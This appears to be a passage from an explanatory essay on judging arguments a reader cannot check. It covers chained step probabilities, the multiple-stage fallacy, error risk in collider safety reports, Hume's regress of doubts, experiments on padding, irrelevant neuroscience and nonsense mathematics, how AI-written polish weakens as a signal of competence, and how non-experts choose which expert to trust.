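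Most of the doubt comes from steps 2 and 3, which the reader couldn't check. The other three steps have an 86% chance of all being right, while all five have a 46% chance. If the steps are independent, confirming step 1, 4 or 5 beyond doubt would raise the total only to 49%. Confirming step 2 would raise it to 51%, and confirming step 3 to 77%. A reader with time to consult one expert should therefore find a statistician.

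In longer arguments, the relation between the steps matters even more. Here is what happens when every step has a 95% chance of being right:

| Number of steps | Lowest possible chance that all hold | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 30 | 0% | 21% | 95% |

If an argument has 5 steps, the reader can treat them as independent and get an estimate that isn't far off in at least one direction. But the individual probabilities of 20 steps barely narrow down the probability that the whole argument holds.

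### Other routes to the conclusion

The 46% is the chance that the essay's argument works. The chance that regulators should ban the additive is higher, because a ban could be right for some other reason. Let H be the claim that they should ban it, and A the claim that all five steps are correct. Then:

P(H) = P(H given A) × P(A) + P(H given not-A) × P(not-A)

The first conditional probability is 1 because the conclusion follows from the steps. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a ban is right even if the argument fails, the total probability that a ban is right is 0.46 + 0.10 × 0.54, or about 51%. If the reader puts that chance at 30%, the total is about 62%. This can exceed the 60% limit because the limit applies to the argument, not to its conclusion.

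A sensible figure for P(H given not-A) depends on which step is likely to fail. If step 4 is wrong and the substitute is expensive, the disease may still be bad enough to justify a ban. If step 3 is wrong, the case for a ban mostly disappears, unless the additive does harm in a way the author didn't consider.

A step can also have more than one source of support. Suppose the author cites a second study, of a different population, that would establish step 3 without the first. If each study has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, there is a 16% chance that both are wrong. The probability of step 3 rises to 84%, and that of the whole argument to 65%. Ernest Adams's refinement of Suppes's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, allows for such cases by giving less weight to the uncertainty of premises that the argument could do without.

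So an essay can grow longer without becoming less likely to be right. On the same evidence, adding a step that the argument needs can only lower the probability of the whole, but new evidence for the existing steps can raise it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga objected that Richard Swinburne's case for Christian belief suffered from dwindling probabilities, since each further claim made the whole less likely. In a Q&A on the Biola University website, William Lane Craig sides with a reply by a philosopher named McGrew, who took into account the extra evidence for or against each further claim. By Craig's account, Plantinga accepted this analysis and said he was objecting only to how Swinburne had first put the argument. Swinburne said he had always meant something like McGrew's version.

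### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

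Yudkowsky uses this forecast as his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an outcome into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* says that almost any claim can be made to look unlikely this way, including claims about things that later happened. It allows that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable. The clearer mistake was to give Trump no better than even odds at the fifth stage, assuming he had already won the first four.

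Yudkowsky's first explanation is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The chain rule needs the chance of passing each stage *given that the candidate passed all the earlier ones*, and people tend to use the chance they would have given it at the start. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 1 candidate in 5 is strong and passes any stage 90% of the time, while the others are weak and pass 40% of the time. Nobody can tell at the start which kind a candidate is, so the chance of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or exactly 50%. But each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong:

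| Stage | Chance of passing, judged at the start | Chance of passing, given success so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

Multiplying the middle column gives an answer about seven times too low. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 72% chance of passing the other two. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes a later article in which Silver thought that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. For the essay, the author's general competence corresponds to the candidate's strength. Yudkowsky adds that people who know the rule still find it hard to follow, because imagining four surprising victories changes their minds much less than seeing them would.

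His second explanation is that people are reluctant to give high probabilities. The markets' 75% in March might have meant an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention. Without a market to support them, those figures would have sounded too high to anyone who had read about how often people are overconfident. The same reluctance can make the estimate for a nearly certain step far too low. The reader put step 1 of the essay at 95%. Someone could divide it into five claims, about product labels, launch dates, sales, diagnoses and case counts, and ask for a probability for each. A cautious reader might say 90% every time, which multiplies to 59%, although nothing about step 1 has changed. A sceptic who wants a low number therefore has an incentive to keep dividing. To match the original 95%, the reader would have to give each of the five claims about 99%.

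The third explanation is that people overlook alternative routes, so a stage they call necessary turns out to be optional. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight Silver had expected in the sixth.

Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use this style of reasoning. The chain rule is a theorem, and the three mistakes are in what people put into it. Very good forecasters routinely divide questions into stages. Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. jefftk's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), pointed to a footnote where he had said that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages going well. He had also looked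 for other routes, and gave the main alternative, reviving the body itself, less than a 0.1% chance. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded a threshold he set beforehand.

jefftk conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine being in a world where the first few stages have succeeded, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thinks a person guessing at a large, uncertain outcome has little else to go on, and that listing the steps at least makes them think about each. He says people who use this method to estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something do much better than those who guess the overall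 rate, though he gives no figures. Two embarrassing examples don't show that the method usually fails, and jefftk asked his readers for more cases where it had failed or succeeded.

A long list of alternative routes to a conclusion deserves as much suspicion as a long list of necessary stages, because it can mislead in the opposite direction, making the conclusion seem too likely. Suppose an author lists ten ways the additive might cause serious harm, through the liver, the hormones, the gut bacteria and so on. If the routes are independent, a reader who is reluctant to give any of them less than 5% will get a 40% chance that at least one is real. If the true figure for each is 0.5%, the chance is only about 5%. The routes may also not be independent. If the additive passes through the body without being absorbed, for instance, that rules out most of them at once.

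### When the argument itself may be flawed

Sometimes an argument's own conclusion is a probability, and a very small one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors have really given the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound, and they may have made a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The formula is the same as for the ban:

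P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, and the first half adds only one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making its calculation more precise would hardly help.

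The adjustment matters most when the stated probability is extreme. Ord and colleagues note that it might change 10% to 10.001%, which is too small a change to matter. Uncertainty about an argument could move an estimate either way, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so the uncertainty should raise it. For the same reason, an extremely high estimate should come down. In the example essay, the author might report that a link as strong as the one in the health records would arise by luck only once in 10,000 tries. That figure assumes that the statistical model is right, and the reader's 40% doubt is mostly about the model, so the figure doesn't make step 3 99.99% certain.

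To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked first at retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 articles in a large biomedical database. Using a statistical model, other researchers estimated that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since journals don't retract every flawed paper. Simple slips are much more common. Hospital staff make dose errors in roughly 1% to 2% of the drugs they administer, even though such errors can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though these were largely rounding and copying mistakes, which often don't change the conclusion. Ord and colleagues suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate for a single simple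 calculation by people assessing risks. They acknowledge that this is a guess, because no reliable statistics existed for risk assessments.

They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A model can leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7. And the theory behind a model can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years by calculating how it had cooled, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay was heating it. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so the chain rule applies again:

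P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

### The collider reports

The test case was the safety of particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collision would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The standard reassurance is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

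In 1999, Dar, De Rujula and colleagues used this argument to estimate the risk of disaster from RHIC at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. An error wouldn't mean that RHIC was dangerous, but the risk from a flawed argument would exceed the stated risk unless the chance of disaster given a flaw was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

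In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument the experts had relied on. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if planets were routinely destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion held. A reader in 1999 would have been right to reject the argument, but not to infer that the collider was dangerous.

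Most of the worry about the LHC concerned tiny black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then produce charged black holes too, and any danger from those would already be apparent. If that argument also failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers cases where the previous one fails, so the extra arguments here reduce the doubt, as the second study did for step 3.

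Ord and colleagues praised this work but didn't think it settled the matter. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, the population at the time, so even a tiny probability meant many expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept no more than 1,000. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. The answer depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows:

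| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 |

The third row combines the 1 in 10,000 that *Probing the Improbable* gives for the LHC with the 1 in 1,000 from its earlier example, and the collider passes on those figures. If a safety argument is flawed, people fall back on what they would have believed without it, and physicists and worried members of the public would disagree about that by several orders of magnitude. The paper is persuasive that the real risk differed from the stated one, but less persuasive that the real risk was too high.

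One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take stated risks at face value. A stated risk of one in a billion, which their method raises to one in a million, then becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the stated risk.

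### Doubts about doubts

If people should allow for mistakes in an argument, and then for mistakes in that allowance, it isn't obvious where they should stop. David Hume thought that reason gives them no stopping point. *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), starts from mathematics, where the rules are certain but people can make mistakes in applying them. A mathematician who has just found a proof should regard it as only probable. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, and grows further when his friends and then other scholars approve.

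So far Hume's argument is much like that of Ord and colleagues, but he takes it further. People who estimate their own reliability may get that estimate wrong, so they must add a new doubt, then a doubt about that one, and so on forever. Hume thought that each doubt weakens the original belief, even when the check comes out in their favour, and that no finite belief can survive endless reductions. He didn't expect anyone to stop believing things as a result, because nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and after the first or second correction the reasoning becomes too strained to influence them. But he could find no error in the argument, and he took people's failure to be moved by it as a sign that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning.

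Hume's arithmetic, at least, is wrong, because an endless series of doubts need not reduce a belief to nothing. A belief that loses 4 percentage points, then 2, then 1, and so on, halving each time, loses only 8 in total. Hume also overlooks that someone who has misjudged their own reliability may still be right about the original question. Suppose a person is right 95% of the time when their judgment of their own reliability is sound and 50% of the time when it isn't, and that the same two figures apply at every level above. Doubting that judgment once lowers their confidence from 95% to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05, or 92.8%. A second round of doubt lowers it to 91.7%. Further rounds bring it closer to 90.9%, but never below.

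Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected that a favourable check should strengthen a belief. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, agrees that Hume needed to argue otherwise, and compares two ways of combining uncertain things. A bet that pays only if all its horses win becomes less likely to pay with each horse added, while a claim becomes more likely to be true with each independent witness who supports it, even if each witness is only slightly more reliable than a coin. Hume seems to have assumed without argument that checking one's own reasoning is like the bet.

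Millican's main objection is that reason doesn't require the endless checking. For example, someone who will lose $1,000 if they solve a quadratic equation incorrectly would normally check the algebra again. Thinking about their general reliability wouldn't help them find the answer, but it would help them decide how much to pay for insurance against a mistake. If their records show that they get such equations right 95% of the time, they should pay up to $50. If they worry that the 95% is wrong, they should recount the records. Assessing how well they judge their own reliability makes sense only if they have information about that too, such as past estimates that were always 3 points too high. They could then lower the 95% to 92%, but they would have no reason to change their answer to the equation. They would almost never have any information to use for a further level of checking.

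The same test works for the essay. The reader put step 3 at 60% because statistical models of diet often go wrong, and may be quite unsure of that figure. If it could equally well be 50% or 70%, the average is still 60%, and the chance that all five steps hold is still about 46%. But if the reader has kept a record of similar estimates and they have usually been 10 points too high, the reader should lower step 3 to 50%, which lowers the chance that all five hold to 39%.

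## Whether padding and technical language make arguments look rigorous

The reader gave step 3 of the example essay a 60% chance of being correct. They might have given it less if the author had said only that the additive accounts for the extra cases, without mentioning a statistical model or a large population. Those mentions are surface cues, features that anyone can see without expertise. Other surface cues include length, polish, equations and citations. Psychologists have tested several of them by adding material that doesn't improve an explanation and checking whether people rate the explanation more highly.

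### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known experiments are in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), which used good and bad explanations of 18 findings in psychology. One finding was the curse of knowledge, in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was just that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which is circular. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe. These details indicated where in the brain something happens, but not why people make the mistake.

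The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts, and all three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, it did not raise novices' ratings of good ones. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and they rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was included.

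But the versions with neuroscience were always longer, and people may just like longer explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested the effects of neuroscience and length separately. They cut some of the versions with neuroscience to the length of the plain ones, and padded some of the plain ones with empty psychological wording. The method section reports 381 participants, though the abstract gives 322. On a scale from −3 to +3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11, while long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12.

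Length and neuroscience each added a little over 0.2 points, independently of each other. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones, so quality mattered about three times as much as either cue. Still, adding both cues to a circular explanation would close nearly two-thirds of that gap. The length effect came from women, who gave long explanations 0.38 and short ones −0.03. Men gave long ones 0.27 and short ones 0.33. The researchers hadn't expected this difference and had no explanation for it.

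In their second experiment, 260 people saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and said which was more satisfying, or that the two were equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain and in 72% when both did. When only the circular one mentioned it, they chose the good one in 51.7%, and undergraduates accounted for most of the drop. One participant liked an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another noticed that mentioning the frontal lobe "just states where the processing is occurring".

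The third experiment tested whether the technical words were responsible. Some people read about "brain scans" and a "visual area", and others about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Both groups gave average ratings of about 0.29, so the technical wording made no difference. Mentioning the brain did raise ratings, since people who read short explanations without neuroscience gave an average of −0.03, although that group came from the first experiment and so is not an ideal comparison.

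### Which readers it affects

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a preregistered online study, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. Their 430 participants ranged from people without a high-school diploma to neuroscience professors. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, on the same scale as before. Neuroscience raised the ratings of people with little expertise, and the effect shrank and then reversed as expertise grew. The published estimates imply roughly these changes in the odds that a reader's rating will be above any given point on the scale:

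| Reader | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 2.7 |
| High-school diploma | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 0.6 |

The statistical model assumes that each extra level of expertise changes the effect by the same factor. Only 37 people had no high-school diploma, so the estimate in the top row is particularly uncertain. People with more education may also differ in other ways that make them harder to impress. Expertise didn't make people good at spotting circularity, since some experts gave circular explanations two or three points out of three.

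In classes between 2008 and 2022, the same researchers also had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Padding the good explanation with neuroscience lowered its rating from 0.83 to 0.28, while the circular explanation barely changed, going from −0.04 to 0.07. Results differed a good deal between years, and the pattern settled only after about 400 students had taken part, which is a reason to give little weight to any result from the 22 students in 2008.

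Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, that covered 60 experiments from 28 publications and 13,800 participants. It found that irrelevant neuroscience had a small effect, which varied a lot between experiments. The effect was stronger for text than for brain images, and when the same person saw material both with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. The results on persuasion matter more for the essay, because an explanation can satisfy people without persuading them.

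Readers' existing beliefs may also matter. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about an invented brain study. Those who liked its result thought the study was sound and the neuroscience persuasive, while those who disliked it criticized the same study. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins point out that the experiments included no version without neuroscience, so they can't show how much the neuroscience contributed.

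The effect may occur because people like explanations that appeal to a more basic science, whether or not the appeal helps. According to Väth and colleagues, later experiments found this preference in several sciences, not only psychology. If so, mentioning biochemistry could make an essay about a disease seem better, as mentioning the brain does for an explanation in psychology.

### Brain images

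In 2008, another team reported that people found articles about brain research more credible when a brain image accompanied them. The finding became widely known, and people sometimes cited the original neuroscience experiments as support for it, although those experiments had used no images. Farah and Hook (2013) reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* and found little support for the idea that brain images have an excessive influence. They also pointed out that an image can carry information, which would be a good reason to be persuaded by it.

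Several teams then failed to reproduce the effect. The largest attempt, by Michael and colleagues in 2013, found an effect close to zero across nearly 2,000 subjects. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins describe another experiment in which people preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, but adding a picture of the brain made no further difference. An essay's illustrations are therefore probably less likely to mislead readers than its prose.

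### Nonsense mathematics

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether an equation could make research look better to educated readers. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science, where he thought people sometimes used mathematics mainly to impress. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on how a foraging people in the Torres Strait share food and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. To one of the two, chosen at random, he added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence said that a mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects" and gave an equation. Neither abstract was about sequential effects, and the equation's symbols referred to nothing in either one.

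Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the abstract with the equation 4.7 points more than the other one, but the result depended on their field:

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

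Eriksson's abstract lists medicine among the fields where the effect did not appear. But with only 16 people, the data fit anything from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 11, so they don't show whether the effect occurs among doctors. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

The added sentence included an equation and also claimed that the researchers had developed a model. Readers who believed this might reasonably have given them credit for the extra work. No version made the same claim without the equation, so we can't tell how much the symbols mattered. Eriksson also notes that scientists and non-scientists may differ in something other than mathematical training. A direct replication is hard to find, so the figures for each field still depend on one small online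 sample.

### Padding that impresses experts

Neuroscientists weren't fooled by irrelevant neuroscience, and people with scientific degrees weren't swayed by a meaningless equation. But a large experiment on length suggests that surface cues can still influence specialists in their own field.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, worked with NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They took ten of its peer reviews and made each one longer without improving it. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in full, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Then 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference, or supervised reviewers, each read either the original or the longer version of one review, for a paper close to their own work.

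The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The largest gain on any single criterion was for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. Evaluators also rated the padded reviews slightly higher for understanding of the paper and for support of their judgments. Evaluators were assigned a version at random, so the padding must have caused the difference.

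These evaluators had the paper and knew the field. They may not have read closely, since judging someone else's review is tedious, but a reader of the example essay may not read closely either. Perhaps knowing a subject helps people recognize irrelevant claims about it but does less to keep them from mistaking a longer text for a more thorough one. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of experiment used such different materials.

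*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites experiments that found people also prefer explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an empty label for the thing they are explaining.

### When difficult writing backfires

Technical language doesn't always help an author. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer reported experiments in which replacing simple words with needlessly long ones made readers think the author less intelligent. Oppenheimer attributed this to fluency, meaning how easily a text reads.

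Oppenheimer's finding can be reconciled with the neuroscience experiments. There, too, technical names added nothing, and plain references to the brain impressed people just as much. People were apparently responding to the presence of a respected science rather than to difficult language. Oppenheimer also asked about the author, and readers can believe a writer they find pompous.

Plain writing also has a risk. Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues have described an easiness effect, in which laypeople who read simplified science texts become more confident in their own judgment of the claims, even though simplifying a text doesn't give them the knowledge to check it. The example essay states step 2 in ordinary words. Enzyme names would have reminded readers that they can't judge biochemistry, and might have led them to ask someone who can. Authors still have good reason to follow Väth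 and colleagues' advice to communicate science in clear and simple language, but being able to follow a sentence easily doesn't mean a reader can tell whether it is true.

### Why readers use surface cues at all

Relying on surface cues can be reasonable. A study of 4.3 million papers found that in almost all journals, papers with longer abstracts received more citations. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) suggests a possible reason, that longer abstracts contain more information, but notes that nobody knows whether abstract length sways experts when they judge quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which accepted articles with longer reviews went on to receive more citations. Length can be a fair guide to quality in general but still mislead people when an author adds unnecessary words.

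Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for how people evaluate what others tell them. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes an automatic check in which readers weigh the source of a claim together with how well the claim fits what they already know. In reading experiments, people slow down at statements that contradict their knowledge, even when instructed to ignore the contradiction. Some then look into the problem, while others move on because the tone is confident.

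This account is a theory, and Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the second part, the willingness to act on a warning. But it would explain why surface cues matter most where readers know least. Someone who knows nothing about how the body breaks down additives has no knowledge that step 2 could contradict, so the check can use little except the source and the style. A circular explanation would pass the check for a similar reason, because it repeats something the reader has already accepted.

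Polished prose used to be some evidence of a writer's competence, because producing it took education and editing. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the theory of costly signals, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is hard to fake. AI systems now let people produce such prose with almost no effort, whatever they know.

If AI helps incompetent authors write polished prose, polish becomes weaker evidence of competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of competent authors and 20% of incompetent ones used to write polished prose. Polish then had a likelihood ratio of 4, enough to raise a reader's estimate that an author was competent from 50% to 80%. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and polish should raise that estimate only to 51%. Clumsy prose also becomes weaker evidence. It would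 once have lowered the estimate from 50% to 20%, but would now lower it only to 33%.

Even before AI, polished writing was better evidence of an author's education than of whether a particular claim was true. Linus Pauling could presumably write well about vitamin C whether or not he was right. A company could also hire a good writer, so polish was always easier for some to produce than for others.

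### An experiment on fluent falsehoods

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people can tell fluent false text from fluent true text. They wrote short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, some accurate and some fabricated. One fabricated summary credited the invention of silk production to a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. The false summaries matched the true ones in length, tone and apparent scholarship. Eighty-one people with no expertise in the topics each read three summaries, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One came with no label, one with a notice that AI had made it, and one with a panel reporting how many of its claims had checked out. These were the average ratings:

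| What accompanied the text | False text | True text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| An AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| A panel on verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

When the texts had no label, people rated the false text slightly higher than the true one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Zhang and colleagues say this confirms what they call the Fluency Trap, in which people trust fluent text whether or not it is true.

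A non-significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal. The range of differences compatible with the data, calculated from the p-value, runs from a 1.7-point advantage for the false text to a 0.7-point advantage for the true text. So people may have had some ability to tell the texts apart, about as large as many of the effects in this field, that an experiment of this size could have missed. A large ability is unlikely, since a gap like the 4.15 points that appeared with the panel is far outside that range.

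The choice of topics is a more serious problem. The true text without a label was always about quantum computing, the false ones were about silk and matcha, and different people rated the true and false texts. If quantum computing sounds less believable than matcha, people might have rated a true text about it no higher than a false one about matcha, even if they were reasonably good at spotting falsehoods. There is some sign of this in the row for the AI label, where the false text was about quantum computing and the true ones were about silk and matcha. In both rows, the quantum computing text got the lower rating.

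The experiment also had no badly written texts, so it can't show that people trusted the texts because they were fluent. Someone who doesn't know the history of China can't tell a real dynasty from an invented one, even if the sentence is clumsy. A few participants did say they relied on style, including one who judged by "how the text was worded and flowed". To measure how much style matters, researchers would need to give people rough and polished versions of the same true and false claims.

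The panel worked well partly because the researchers made sure it was always right. When they tested an automatic version on 200 answers from an AI model, its score separated false answers from true ones barely better than chance.

The economic argument that AI makes polish a weaker signal doesn't depend on this experiment. If AI lets incompetent authors write as well as competent ones, readers can't use good writing to tell them apart. How much readers still rely on polish is uncertain.

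### How large the effects are

The experiments used different scales, so the simplest way to compare them is to express each difference as a share of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top:

| What researchers added or changed | Readers | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| A good explanation instead of a circular one (2015) | Students and online workers | 12% |
| Irrelevant neuroscience (2015) | The same people | 4% |
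| Extra length (2015) | The same people | 4% |
| Useless padding in peer reviews | Machine-learning researchers | 9% |
| A meaningless equation | Humanities and social science degrees | 7% |
| A meaningless equation | Mathematics, science and technology degrees | −1% |
| A brain image | Laypeople | About 0% |

These effects are small, but an author can use several cues at once. The effects of the two additions in the 2015 experiment add up to about 0.45 points, or a quarter of the typical spread in ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a reader who is convinced by half of all weak essays would be convinced by about 60% of them once both cues were added. By Alexander's reasoning, being convinced would then be weaker evidence that an essay's conclusion is true. If the same reader is convinced by 90% of true arguments and starts out 5% confident that the additive causes the disease, a convincing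 essay should raise their confidence to about 7% instead of 9%.

That loss is minor compared with the loss from not knowing the subject. The specialist in the earlier calculation went from the same 5% to 49%. Removing every surface cue from the example essay would not make the reader much better at judging it, although padding could still change a close choice between two essays.

Readers can test whether a technical sentence is padding by removing it and checking what the argument loses. The bad explanation of the curse of knowledge is plainly circular once the reference to the frontal lobe is removed, so that reference is padding. The biochemistry in step 2 isn't padding, because nothing else connects the additive to the gut, but the reader still has to find someone who can tell them whether it is true.

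## Whether non-experts can pick the right expert

Goldman and Anderson think that a reader who can't judge the biochemistry in step 2 can still judge which biochemists are reliable. Levy disagrees. He accepts that their criteria, which include credentials, agreement and track records, separate reliable experts from unreliable ones. But he thinks that in a long-running dispute, applying the criteria well takes expertise that the reader doesn't have.

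### Why the criteria may need an expert

Goldman holds that agreement counts for more when experts reach their views independently. But scientists rely on one another all the time, as Hardwig's physicists did, usually with good reason. They also ignore some lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. Climate contrarians call this kind of reliance groupthink. Levy thinks only someone who knows a field well can tell how much its members should defer to one another. Citation counts can't replace that knowledge, since researchers may rarely cite dissenters either because their work is weak or because the majority has united against them.

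Track records are also harder to judge than they seem. A car owner can tell that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In larger disputes, experts disagree about what happened. Studies have attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, but there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions.

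Credentials and interests can mislead too. Frederick Seitz, who helped industry campaigns to cast doubt on established science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Tobacco companies paid for real research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and it takes some expertise to see why that money was more corrupting than a government grant. Levy concludes that novices who use the criteria to settle such disputes are doing much the same as Ballantyne's trespassers, and that their verdicts are at least as unreliable.

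On his account, people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the scientists who work there, while someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions recommend. A viewer of Fox News and a reader of the *New York Times* are both being sensible when they trust someone their usual source introduces as an expert. If one of them ends up with the wrong expert, it is probably because they started from the wrong institutions, and checking credentials more carefully won't fix that.

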